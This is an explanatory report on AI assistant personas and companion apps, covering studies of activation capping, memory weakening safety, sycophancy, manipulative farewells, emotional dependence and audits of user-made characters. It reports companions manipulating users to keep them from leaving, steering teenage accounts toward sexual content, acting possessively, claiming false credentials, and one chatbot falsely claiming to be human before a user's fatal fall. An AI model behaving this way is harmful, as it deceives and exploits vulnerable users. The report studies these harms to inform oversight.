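Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, called activation capping, which sets a floor on how far a model can move from the assistant. If *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the assistant axis and *τ* is the floor, the software replaces *h* with:

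*h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)*

*⟨h, v⟩* measures how assistant-like the activations are. Suppose *v* has length one and the floor is 5. If *⟨h, v⟩* is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of the assistant direction and brings *⟨h, v⟩* back to 5. If *⟨h, v⟩* is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the adversarial persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores for knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following or emotional intelligence. Anthropic reports that capping also prevented the response encouraging self-harm in the simulated Llama conversation. The method is less suited to a product that offers fictional characters, because it keeps the model close to the default character they are supposed to replace.

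### When the assistant has the user's history

Stored memories can weaken safety even when they contain nothing harmful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with a test called PS-Bench. They gave assistants histories of ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans, then sent harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm and financial crime. The comparison assistant received the same prompt with all the user's information removed.

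They combined five models with five memory systems, and the average rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations. The table shows the smallest and largest increases, with one from GPT-4o between them:

| Model and memory system | Without memory | With memory | Difference | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 23.1% | 26.8% | 3.7 points | 16% |
| GPT-4o, MemU | 14.5% | 29.3% | 14.8 points | 102% |
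| DeepSeek-V3.2, LDAgent | 9.0% | 30.9% | 21.9 points | 244% |

The persona effect measures how much an option adds to a model's failure rate, so the total rate can be unacceptable even when the effect is small. GPT-4o-mini already gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of the requests without memory, and memory added only 3.7 points.

Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to "intent legitimation", in which personal details make a harmful request look innocent. In one example, an assistant with memories of a user's hiking treats a harmful request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. The kind of memory mattered more than the amount. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, failures rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme. Mem0, which stores more abstract summaries, generally reduced safety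 less than systems that keep detailed episodes.

Some categories changed far more than the averages. With one memory system, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers about self-harm rose from 1 percent to 39.8 percent. These exact rates may not apply to current products, because an automated judge scored the answers and current products use newer models. But a persona that encourages people to confide in it will collect memories related to the most dangerous requests it receives, and a test on a blank account would not reveal how it handles those requests.

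### Matching a user's personality or opinions

A provider might also adapt an assistant to resemble its user in personality or opinion. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, separated the two in an experiment they registered in August 2025. They had 1,000 people in the UK talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. A prompt made the model extroverted or introverted and, independently, for or against the proposition.

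Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had little effect. Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. Matching opinions had a clearer effect, and people found an assistant that shared their view more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The standardized association with trust was 0.218 for matching opinions and −0.069 for matching personalities.

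People changed their minds more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, even though they rated an agreeing assistant as more persuasive. The extroverted and introverted versions of the assistant changed opinions by almost the same amount. The conversations were short and covered topics that the researchers chose for their low stakes, so the results don't show how months of agreement would affect people.

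The ratings are worrying because a provider that chooses personas by how much users trust or like them will tend to favour those that agree with the user, whatever their tone. A request for a more outgoing assistant is also a much weaker reason to change the assistant's opinions than a product team might assume, because its opinions affected trust separately from its tone, and more strongly.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to change one trait without changing others. The prompts targeted extroversion, but the extroverted model also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded on a personality questionnaire. A control labelled "more outgoing" could therefore make an assistant more agreeable without the user asking for it.

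### Keeping warmth while protecting accuracy

One approach is to vary the tone with the task. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, its mathematics score stayed within 1.1 points of the baseline, and its trivia score was the highest of any prompt they tried. They also trained models to be direct on mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional on medical questions and warm when giving emotional support. This raised Qwen's score for honesty under pressure from 31 to 51 percent, but cut Llama's coding score from 43 to 32 percent. Llama also still agreed with users in more than 90 percent of the sycophancy tests.

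Evidence from newer models suggests that a well-written prompt can do better. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user pressured each model over five messages, and a judge scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge what the user had shared. The models were not retrained to be warmer, so this isn't a replication of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2 to 64.4 percent of the scenarios designed to test for it.

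A prompt that put accuracy first reduced Gemini's sycophancy from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. A provider that measured only sycophancy would have counted the prompt as a clear success. GPT-6-Astra showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Its sycophancy fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, while its failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent.

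The researchers then wrote a prompt that kept the accuracy rules and added proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more on the four models they tried, and no model failed on acknowledgement in more than 2 of the 110 scenarios. Gemini's sycophancy rate was still 24.9 percent, while GPT-6-Astra's was 8.2 percent. The researchers had adjusted the prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so a provider would have to test it on other conversations. Those conversations need to run for several turns, because with the ordinary prompt, 94 percent of the sycophantic failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply.

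## Companion modes and emotional dependence

A companion may talk with the same person every day for years, so a test of five or even fifty messages can miss most of its effect on that person. Providers build companion modes out of separate features, such as memory, claims of feeling and rewards for closeness, so they could approve some of these and refuse others instead of making one decision about the whole mode.

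### Ani, from its launch to January 2026

xAI launched Ani in July 2025 for Grok's paying subscribers. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, describes a 22-year-old blonde character who strips to her underwear on command. An "affection system" decides, from what the user says, whether Ani blushes or sends a heart, and an explicit mode adds lingerie and more provocative dialogue. Desmarais got some of these details by asking Grok, and a chatbot can be wrong about its own product.

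xAI's written instructions for the character point the same way, though. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, they called Ani "codependent" and told the model to "be explicit and initiate", with the most explicit material held back until the user reached a certain level of engagement.

Apple's and Google's app stores still listed Grok as suitable for teenagers or for 12-year-olds. Grok told Desmarais that the explicit mode required age authentication. But the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, said that one of its employees got Ani to describe itself as a child and make sexual remarks before the employee had turned that mode on.

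Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested Grok up to January 2026 with accounts for ages 13 to 17. Its report, *Grok and @grok on X*, describes the companion Ani still steering chats towards sex. Time spent talking to a companion raised the "relationship level", and daily streaks unlocked clothing. The app sent notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones. Companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends.

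Teenagers who gave their true age in the app got only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to answer in the adult companions' voices, with explicit content. The website did not ask users their age. xAI may have changed any of this since January.

### What the separate features do

Companions usually store what they remember about users as summaries. In De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), for example, the software used GPT-4 after every ten messages to summarize information about the user in under 200 words, then added the summary to later prompts.

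Memory had little effect on attachment in the largest trial so far. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Access raised ratings of how much the chatbot seemed like a friend by about 3 points, but mostly left liking and attachment unchanged. This may be because warm versions seemed personalised even when they remembered nothing. Memory still needs testing, because Replika users can build up far more history than this trial allowed, and Guo and colleagues found that memory also reduced safety.

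A companion's claimed feelings come from instructions or training that give the character moods, needs and a past. Kirk and colleagues varied these claims together with humour, self-disclosure and other relationship-building behaviour, so their results show only the combined effect. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher on a measure of how conscious AI seems than people given relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious. A single conversation did not change that belief.

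De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes that a companion that claims to be lonely appeals both to people's desire for comfort when they are distressed and to their desire to comfort others who seem distressed. A user who leaves it gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need help. This would help explain why some people find it hard to stop, but the hypothesis has only indirect support so far.

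An AI initiates a message when a timer or other trigger causes the software to prompt the model. The chatbot in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* checked in after two minutes of silence, while the person was still in the chat. Grok's notifications reach people who have closed the app. None of the trials described here tested AI-initiated messages separately from other features. Someone who lives alone might welcome a message asking how a hospital appointment went, but a notification that resumes a sexual scenario is hard to defend as concern for the user. A reviewer therefore has to read the messages and check what triggers them.

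No trial has tested rewards for closeness separately either, but the objection to them doesn't depend on one. Ani's levels and streaks rewarded time and attention whether or not that time helped the user. Someone who took a week off to see friends would have lost a streak. A provider could remove the scoring without changing the character's personality.

Sexual content needs only permission in the system prompt, and xAI added the requirement to unlock it. An adult who wants an erotic character harms nobody else by having one, which is a good argument for allowing it. Using explicit scenes to reward engagement and relying on a birth date that a 14-year-old can invent are separate decisions. Sexual content can also become part of a relationship that the user values, as Replika's maker learned when it removed erotic roleplay in 2023.

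### Appeals to stay

The best evidence about any single feature concerns how companions reply when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified each reply.

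Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37.4 percent of cases. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can operate without it.

The audit covered replies but not the instructions behind them. Some companies may have asked for this behaviour. In other cases, a character's author may have written a clingy personality, or the model may have learned it from romantic fiction. A provider can stop the behaviour whatever its cause.

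To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and measured what people did next. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

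| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

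Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other replies, but enjoyment explained neither. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in 75.4 percent of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many, including one who told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough," were simply being polite.

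Guilt didn't explain the effect either, which counts somewhat against De Freitas's idea about caregiving. But these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt may develop only in longer relationships.

A provider can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem. People stayed longest after the hint, and it made them no more likely to quit, although they recognised it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. It worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

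The extra time averaged less than two minutes, and nobody has measured what hundreds of such delays do to a regular user. Most conversations also end without a goodbye. The researchers found goodbyes in 23.2 percent of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5 percent on Flourish. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, though, so these replies mostly reach the people who use a companion most. Because the replies have no benefit, a provider can rule them out without waiting for a longer trial.

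### The case for companions

Many people say companions help them, and some experiments support this. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. The two effects were almost the same size, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing felt lonelier.

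The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group, because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. The results held when the researchers included those who had missed one confusing question.

In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely after each session, with their average loneliness score falling from 36.6 to 30.7. Their scores after talking were lower overall than those of 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire, and significantly lower on four of the seven days. The researchers attribute this relief mainly to people feeling heard by the chatbot. Loneliness drifted down over the week in both groups, but the companion reduced it by a similar amount each day after the first, so the relief didn't build up.

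A companion is also available at any hour, and doesn't judge or grow tired of a subject. For someone who is housebound or recently bereaved, the realistic alternative may be having no one to talk to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also examined 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika. Almost a fifth mentioned loneliness, and 89 percent of those were positive. For ChatGPT, 0.4 percent of reviews mentioned loneliness. One Replika reviewer whose girlfriend had just left wrote that the app "listens to me and we have conversations that feel relaxing and calming".

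The most serious testimony comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, summarised by De Freitas. Thirty of them wrote, unprompted, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. People who write reviews or keep using an app are more likely to have liked it, and the survey can't establish what would have happened without Replika. Even so, a team that refuses all companions because of their risks should count the loss of help like this as a harm.

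Companions may also give people practice at talking. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18 percent used AI companions to practise social interactions. De Freitas also describes a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. But in a 21-day trial with 183 people, daily companion chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, and the word games were more habit-forming.

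The comparison least favourable to chatbots comes from the University of British Columbia. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another new student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

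De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Those points are fair, but they don't explain why a chatbot designed to be supportive did no better than one written sentence. The two sets of experiments also measured different things. A companion can make someone feel less lonely right after a conversation but leave them just as lonely after two weeks. A provider can honestly advertise the immediate relief, but has much less support for advertising a lasting reduction in loneliness.

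### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested how a companion's appeal changes over time. They changed Llama-3.1-70B's activations, using the method described earlier, to produce five versions ranging from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the most eager for a relationship). They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 people to one version and to either emotional conversations or discussions of UK policy. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later.

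People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some appeal and the relationship-avoiding ones had gained some. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Relationship-seeking versions did increase attachment. Averaged over the month, people who used them were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10.3 points better understood and relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more. Over the four weeks, their sense of being understood declined and their sadness grew, mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. They were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

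At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend their own time saying goodbye, about twice the rate among people who had had only one conversation.

Kirk and colleagues then found that 23 percent of participants became sadder at endings while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they consider an early signal of dependency. That figure shouldn't be read as a rate of dependence, since average sadness at endings rose with every version of the chatbot, mainly as the study closed. The comparison between groups is more useful. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking version than among those given a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also emotional, as they would be with a companion, the difference was 9 points.

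The month of conversations had no measurable effect on people's mental health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warm versions, but this faded too. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests policy talk helped a little and emotional talk had no effect, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to those two groups at random.

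Most of these results compare warm models with deliberately cold ones, so they exaggerate what a friendly preset would add to an ordinary assistant. But ordinary assistants are already fairly warm, with Kirk and colleagues putting the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on their scale. Both appeal and attachment peaked at 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. A team that chose the persona users said they liked best would probably also choose the one they became most attached to.

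These results also matter to providers that don't sell companions. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Of those, 68 percent had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used a dedicated companion.

### Attachment, dependence and heavy use

Attachment is common among companion users and isn't harmful in itself. De Freitas lists four signs of attachment that psychologists look for in human relationships: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and feeling secure enough to go out and do things. Replika users surveyed by De Freitas and colleagues felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

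The fourth sign, harm, separates a good attachment from a bad one, and it has the least evidence behind it. Dependence requires harm, so someone who would be sad to lose a companion but sees friends as often as before is attached without being dependent. By this standard, Kirk and colleagues showed that a relationship-seeking model increases attachment, but not that it makes the average person dependent within a month, since average wellbeing hardly moved. However, a trial of 2,028 people could easily miss a serious harm that affects one user in a thousand.

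*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the study most often cited for the claim that chatbots make people lonely, but it can't settle whether they do. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between these groups, but the October revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

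People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, but this is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount, so heavy use may cause loneliness, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the design can't establish causation for personal factors such as how long people used the chatbot.

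The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the link between heavy use and loneliness. In the Replika survey, 90 percent of the students were lonely, compared with 53 percent of similar students elsewhere. If lonely people seek out companions, heavy users will be lonelier than light ones even when the companion does them no harm. The lack of differences between the assigned groups doesn't prove safety either, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

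MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* reports that only a small share of people turn to ChatGPT for emotional support, and that this group uses it far more than most. A provider could therefore treat a person's rising use of a companion as a reason to check on them, whether heavy use leads to emotional reliance or the reverse.

### Simulating young users

Ethics boards would not let researchers give children an unsafe companion to study the effects, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to play the young users in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. The simulated users covered four age groups (3–6, 7–13, 14–18 and 19–29), each with characters of low, moderate and high vulnerability. In each trial, a simulated user talked to a companion for 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. The researchers ran 432 trials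 across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each simulated user had traits, such as separation anxiety, rated from 0 to 1. After each day, another model adjusted these ratings by up to 0.2. A further model turned them into private thoughts that guided what the user said next. GPT-4.1 scored the companion's behaviour from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). On 100 sampled episodes, its scores agreed well with the consensus of three human experts (weighted kappa 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

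The companions did worst with simulated 19-to-29-year-olds, whom an age limit of 18 wouldn't protect. They averaged 2.64 with this group, 2.91 with 3-to-6-year-olds, and 3.17 with the two age groups in between. With young adults, the models were particularly poor at encouraging independence (1.92) and helping people connect with others (2.06). They handled explicit dangers better. When simulated teenagers tested the limits of intimacy, all six models did worse with the moderately vulnerable ones than with the highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs don't.

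Shen and colleagues also conclude that safety erodes over time and that tests should cover about 20 days, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They counted the trials in which a companion's average score so far was at least as high as its first-day score. That share is 100 percent on day one by definition. If daily scores only varied at random, it would still drop to near half, because about half of the trials would have started with an above-average score. By day 30, the six models had shares of 37.5 to 55.6 percent. Some of them may have deteriorated, but this measure can't separate deterioration from chance.

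This kind of simulation can find bad replies before any child reads them, and it is cheap enough to run on every proposed companion. But it can't show how a companion affects a real child. In the simulation, a model raises the user's anxiety according to rules the researchers wrote. A real child may get bored, have a parent who takes the tablet away, or become attached in a way the researchers didn't anticipate.

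### Complaints and the fine against Replika

Regulators have so far acted mainly on grounds that are easier to prove than dependence. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for breaking data protection rules. Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no effective age check although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika makes anyone dependent to reach these findings.

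In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika. They alleged that Luka used misleading claims to market the app to vulnerable people and designed its companions to encourage emotional dependence. Allegations about dependence are hard to prove, for the same reasons that the trials are hard to interpret. Manipulative farewells would be much easier to document, because an investigator would need only an account and a list of goodbyes to send.

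In September 2025, while families were suing Character.AI over harm to their children, the commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions for harm to minors and how they make money from engagement. Such orders collect information and don't accuse a company of breaking the law. The seven included Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but not Luka.

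## Assistants and characters made by users

A provider with six presets can test each one at length before release. A reviewer working 2,000 hours a year who spent one minute on each of Character.AI's eighteen million characters would need 150 years to finish. When the public writes the personas, the provider has to rely on general rules, automatic checks and reports from users, and it often learns about a bad character only after people have talked to it.

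### From first draft to removal

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on Character.AI, describes the form people fill in to create a character. Only a name and a greeting are required. Creators can add a description, a definition and a tagline that helps people find the character, and the service gives all of this to a language model as instructions. New characters are public unless the creator chooses otherwise. Many creators put a whole family or classroom into one chatbot, so a reviewer may have to judge several characters at once.

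Character.AI automatically filters slurs and profanity by keyword, but the researchers still found a chatbot whose description called it a "pedophile", which they reported. Better keyword lists would not help much with the personas that worry reviewers most, because a creator can avoid every banned word and still describe a boyfriend who forbids the user to see friends. Keyword filters may also block harmless personas, such as a crime-story villain whose description needs several banned words.

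According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, OpenAI may run automatic checks before a creator can share a custom GPT widely or list it in the GPT Store, its public catalogue. A creator whose GPT fails can edit it, appeal or keep it for private use. Creators can also edit a GPT after publication, and users get the changes when the creator selects "Update", so people may be using a different version from the one that passed the check.

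Once a character is public, the service decides how prominently to show it. Character.AI displays each character's interaction count. It has also sent users emails from new characters to draw them further into the catalogue, a practice that *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls growth hacking. When the GPT Store opened in 2024, OpenAI planned to pay American creators based on how much people used their GPTs, according to its *Introducing the GPT Store*. Paying by engagement gives creators a reason to write personas that are hard to stop using.

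After publication, providers depend heavily on users' reports. These work best when a character offends someone. A person who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain, and nobody else sees the conversation. Reports can also lead providers to remove assistants that may not have broken any rules. In a forum thread, *Who can an established builder contact with issues?*, the creator of a GPT called Prompt Perfect wrote that OpenAI had removed it for breaking usage policies after six months in the store, although nothing in it had changed. Another user guessed that reports had triggered the removal. OpenAI's side isn't public, but the creator also complained that there was nobody to ask. While an appeal is under way, the creator can use the GPT privately but can't edit or share it.

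OpenAI checks plugins, which are replacing GPTs, more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their identity, pass automated scans and wait for a review team's approval. New versions of the instructions go through their own checks. If the plugin connects to an outside service, the publisher must also supply five test cases where it should work and three where it should refuse or hold back. A plugin that contains only instructions needs no test cases. This exemption makes sense if the main worry is a faulty payment tool, but a persona may consist entirely of instructions, and a reviewer would most want to see cases where it should hold back.

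### What creators can set

The four best-known services gave creators similar tools but very different audiences.

| Service | What the creator sets | Who can use the result | Examples of limits | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom GPTs | Instructions, files, tools, sample questions | The creator, a workspace, anyone with a link, or the public | Early store rules banned romantic GPTs and profane names | No new ones on personal accounts |
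| Google's Gems | Name, instructions, files | The creator and people they share it with | Google's Prohibited Use Policy | Read-only on personal accounts |
| Meta's AI Studio | Name, personality, tone, picture, tagline | The creator, followers and friends, or the public | No unauthorised celebrities or religious figures | No new or edited characters |
| Character.AI | Name, greeting, tagline, description, definition | The public by default | Keyword filter for slurs and profanity | In operation |

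Gems are the easiest of these to police. Google's *You can now share your custom Gems in the Gemini app* compares sharing a Gem to sharing a file in Google Drive, so most people get one from someone they know. Google may still remove a Gem when its systems detect a possible violation, according to *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*. Siddiqui reports that recipients of Skills, which replace Gems, get an email inviting them to review the Skill before they install it. Users of a GPT from the public store can't view its settings.

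Instagram creators could use Meta's AI Studio to invent characters or to set up an AI version of themselves that answered fans' messages. They could choose which topics the AI avoided and which people it replied to, and Meta labelled the replies as AI-generated (Meta, 2024).

Meta stopped accepting new characters in August 2026, saying it wanted to focus on products built around its newer model, Muse Spark. OpenAI and Google followed with their own restrictions within about three months. Their replacements are mainly for tasks, though users can still describe a character with the same kind of instructions.

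### What audits have found

The newest large audit covers medical GPTs. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the GPT Store in January 2026 with 171 medical keywords and found 6,233 relevant GPTs. They examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each GPT's name, description and sample questions, and scored it from 0 to 1 for the risk that it broke OpenAI's policies. Scores were above the threshold of 0.45 for 49.8 percent of the GPTs examined.

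The scores cover how creators presented their GPTs, so they don't show that half of the GPTs gave dangerous advice. OpenAI's policy was also unclear about whether a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable. An algorithm set the threshold by dividing the scores into two groups, and it would have produced two groups even if every GPT had complied. However, human reviewers checked a fifth of the sample and agreed with around nine in ten of the automatic judgements.

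The researchers also asked each GPT a diagnostic question five times. The GPTs averaged 0.92 out of 1 for the accuracy and quality of their answers, but about a quarter scored 0.8 or less. Five scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, which was arguably the correct response.

Popularity did not indicate quality. Among the most used GPTs, 54.3 percent were over the policy threshold, compared with 33.6 percent of the least used, although the paper also describes the most popular group as slightly less risky, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with reviews. Nine in ten of the GPTs had no ratings, so a provider that relies on users to identify bad medical assistants will be slow to find them.

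OpenAI requires public GPTs that send data to outside services to link to a valid privacy policy. Of the 170 medical GPTs with such connections, only 73 had a policy the researchers could open. Some of the others had broken links or led to services that no longer existed. This failure should have been easy to catch, because a program could test the links every day. Repeated tests are needed because links that worked at publication can fail later.

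The audit also suggests how a small team could police a large catalogue. Only 121 of the 6,233 GPTs had 10,000 or more conversations, few enough for people to review individually. A single account had published 690 GPTs, so checking that account would have covered 11 percent of the catalogue. Thousands of rarely used GPTs would be left to automatic checks, and one of them could still hurt somebody, but reviewers would spend their time on the GPTs that most people use.

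Earlier audits found similar problems. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* describes a TechCrunch survey, done soon after the store opened, that found many GPTs that appeared to break its rules. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that a later project, GPTracker, flagged more than 2,000 violations. The models behind those GPTs have since changed, but the store still seems to rely on light checks.

Character.AI is harder to audit because the worst outcomes occur within long private conversations. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) collected 2.1 million English greetings, but greetings show only what creators intended. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested replies by having nine simulated users talk to two Character.AI characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, in 25 scenarios, producing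 1,586 pairs of messages. In the category of reply where harm was most concentrated, 60.3 percent of responses to messages showing risky intent were harmful. The rate across all replies would be lower, but the researchers had avoided characters with openly toxic traits, so these harmful replies came from the milder end of the catalogue.

### Four difficult kinds of character

Romantic characters are popular and hard to define. OpenAI's early rules banned GPTs made for romantic companionship, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several. Character.AI allows romantic characters, and its catalogue includes a "Toxic Girlfriend" and a "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend". A cruel lover may be part of a story the user is directing or the closest thing the user has to a relationship, and reviewers can't tell which from the character's name. They learn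 more by messaging the character as a user in real distress might and checking whether it stops being cruel.

Characters that play therapists or other professionals can claim authority they don't have. The crawl of Character.AI greetings found bots that explicitly claimed to be therapists and invited users to discuss self-harm. In 2025, 404 Media reported that user-made therapist characters on Instagram claimed to be licensed and gave invented licence numbers. Several American states now restrict such claims. A character can explain breathing exercises or help someone prepare for an appointment without pretending to hold a licence, so a ban on false credentials removes very little that is useful. A character's name can also imply authority that nobody has checked, and Ogundoyin and colleagues give "Instant Diagnosis AI" as an example.

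A small disclaimer at the edge of the screen is a weak remedy when the character contradicts it. If a user asks a "psychologist" character whether the disclaimer is true and it replies that it has a doctorate, the provider is giving conflicting answers, and the false one comes from the character the user has been confiding in.

Characters based on real people can mislead users and harm the people depicted, even if those people never used the product. NBC News found characters in Meta's AI Studio resembling Taylor Swift, Donald Trump, Jesus and Adolf Hitler, all against Meta's rules. Many had slightly altered names, such as "Taylor Swif". Meta deleted the ones NBC pointed out but left others depicting the same figures, according to Arpu's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots*. A provider makes better use of a report if it also searches for similar characters.

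Blocking a list of celebrities does not protect private people. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered in 2006. Character.AI removed it after the family complained. No filter would have recognised her name, so a provider needs a quick way for anyone to report a character, even without an account. Consent is a clearer rule than fame because it distinguishes Meta's AI versions of Instagram creators, which the creators approved, from a fan's unapproved copy of the same person.

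The most dangerous claim a character can make about itself may be that it is human. In August 2025, Reuters reported that "Big sis Billie", a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, had repeatedly told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real and had given him an address in New York. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties after a stroke, fell while hurrying to meet Billie and died of his injuries. Meta had created Billie itself, but any user who creates a character could write the same claim into its greeting.

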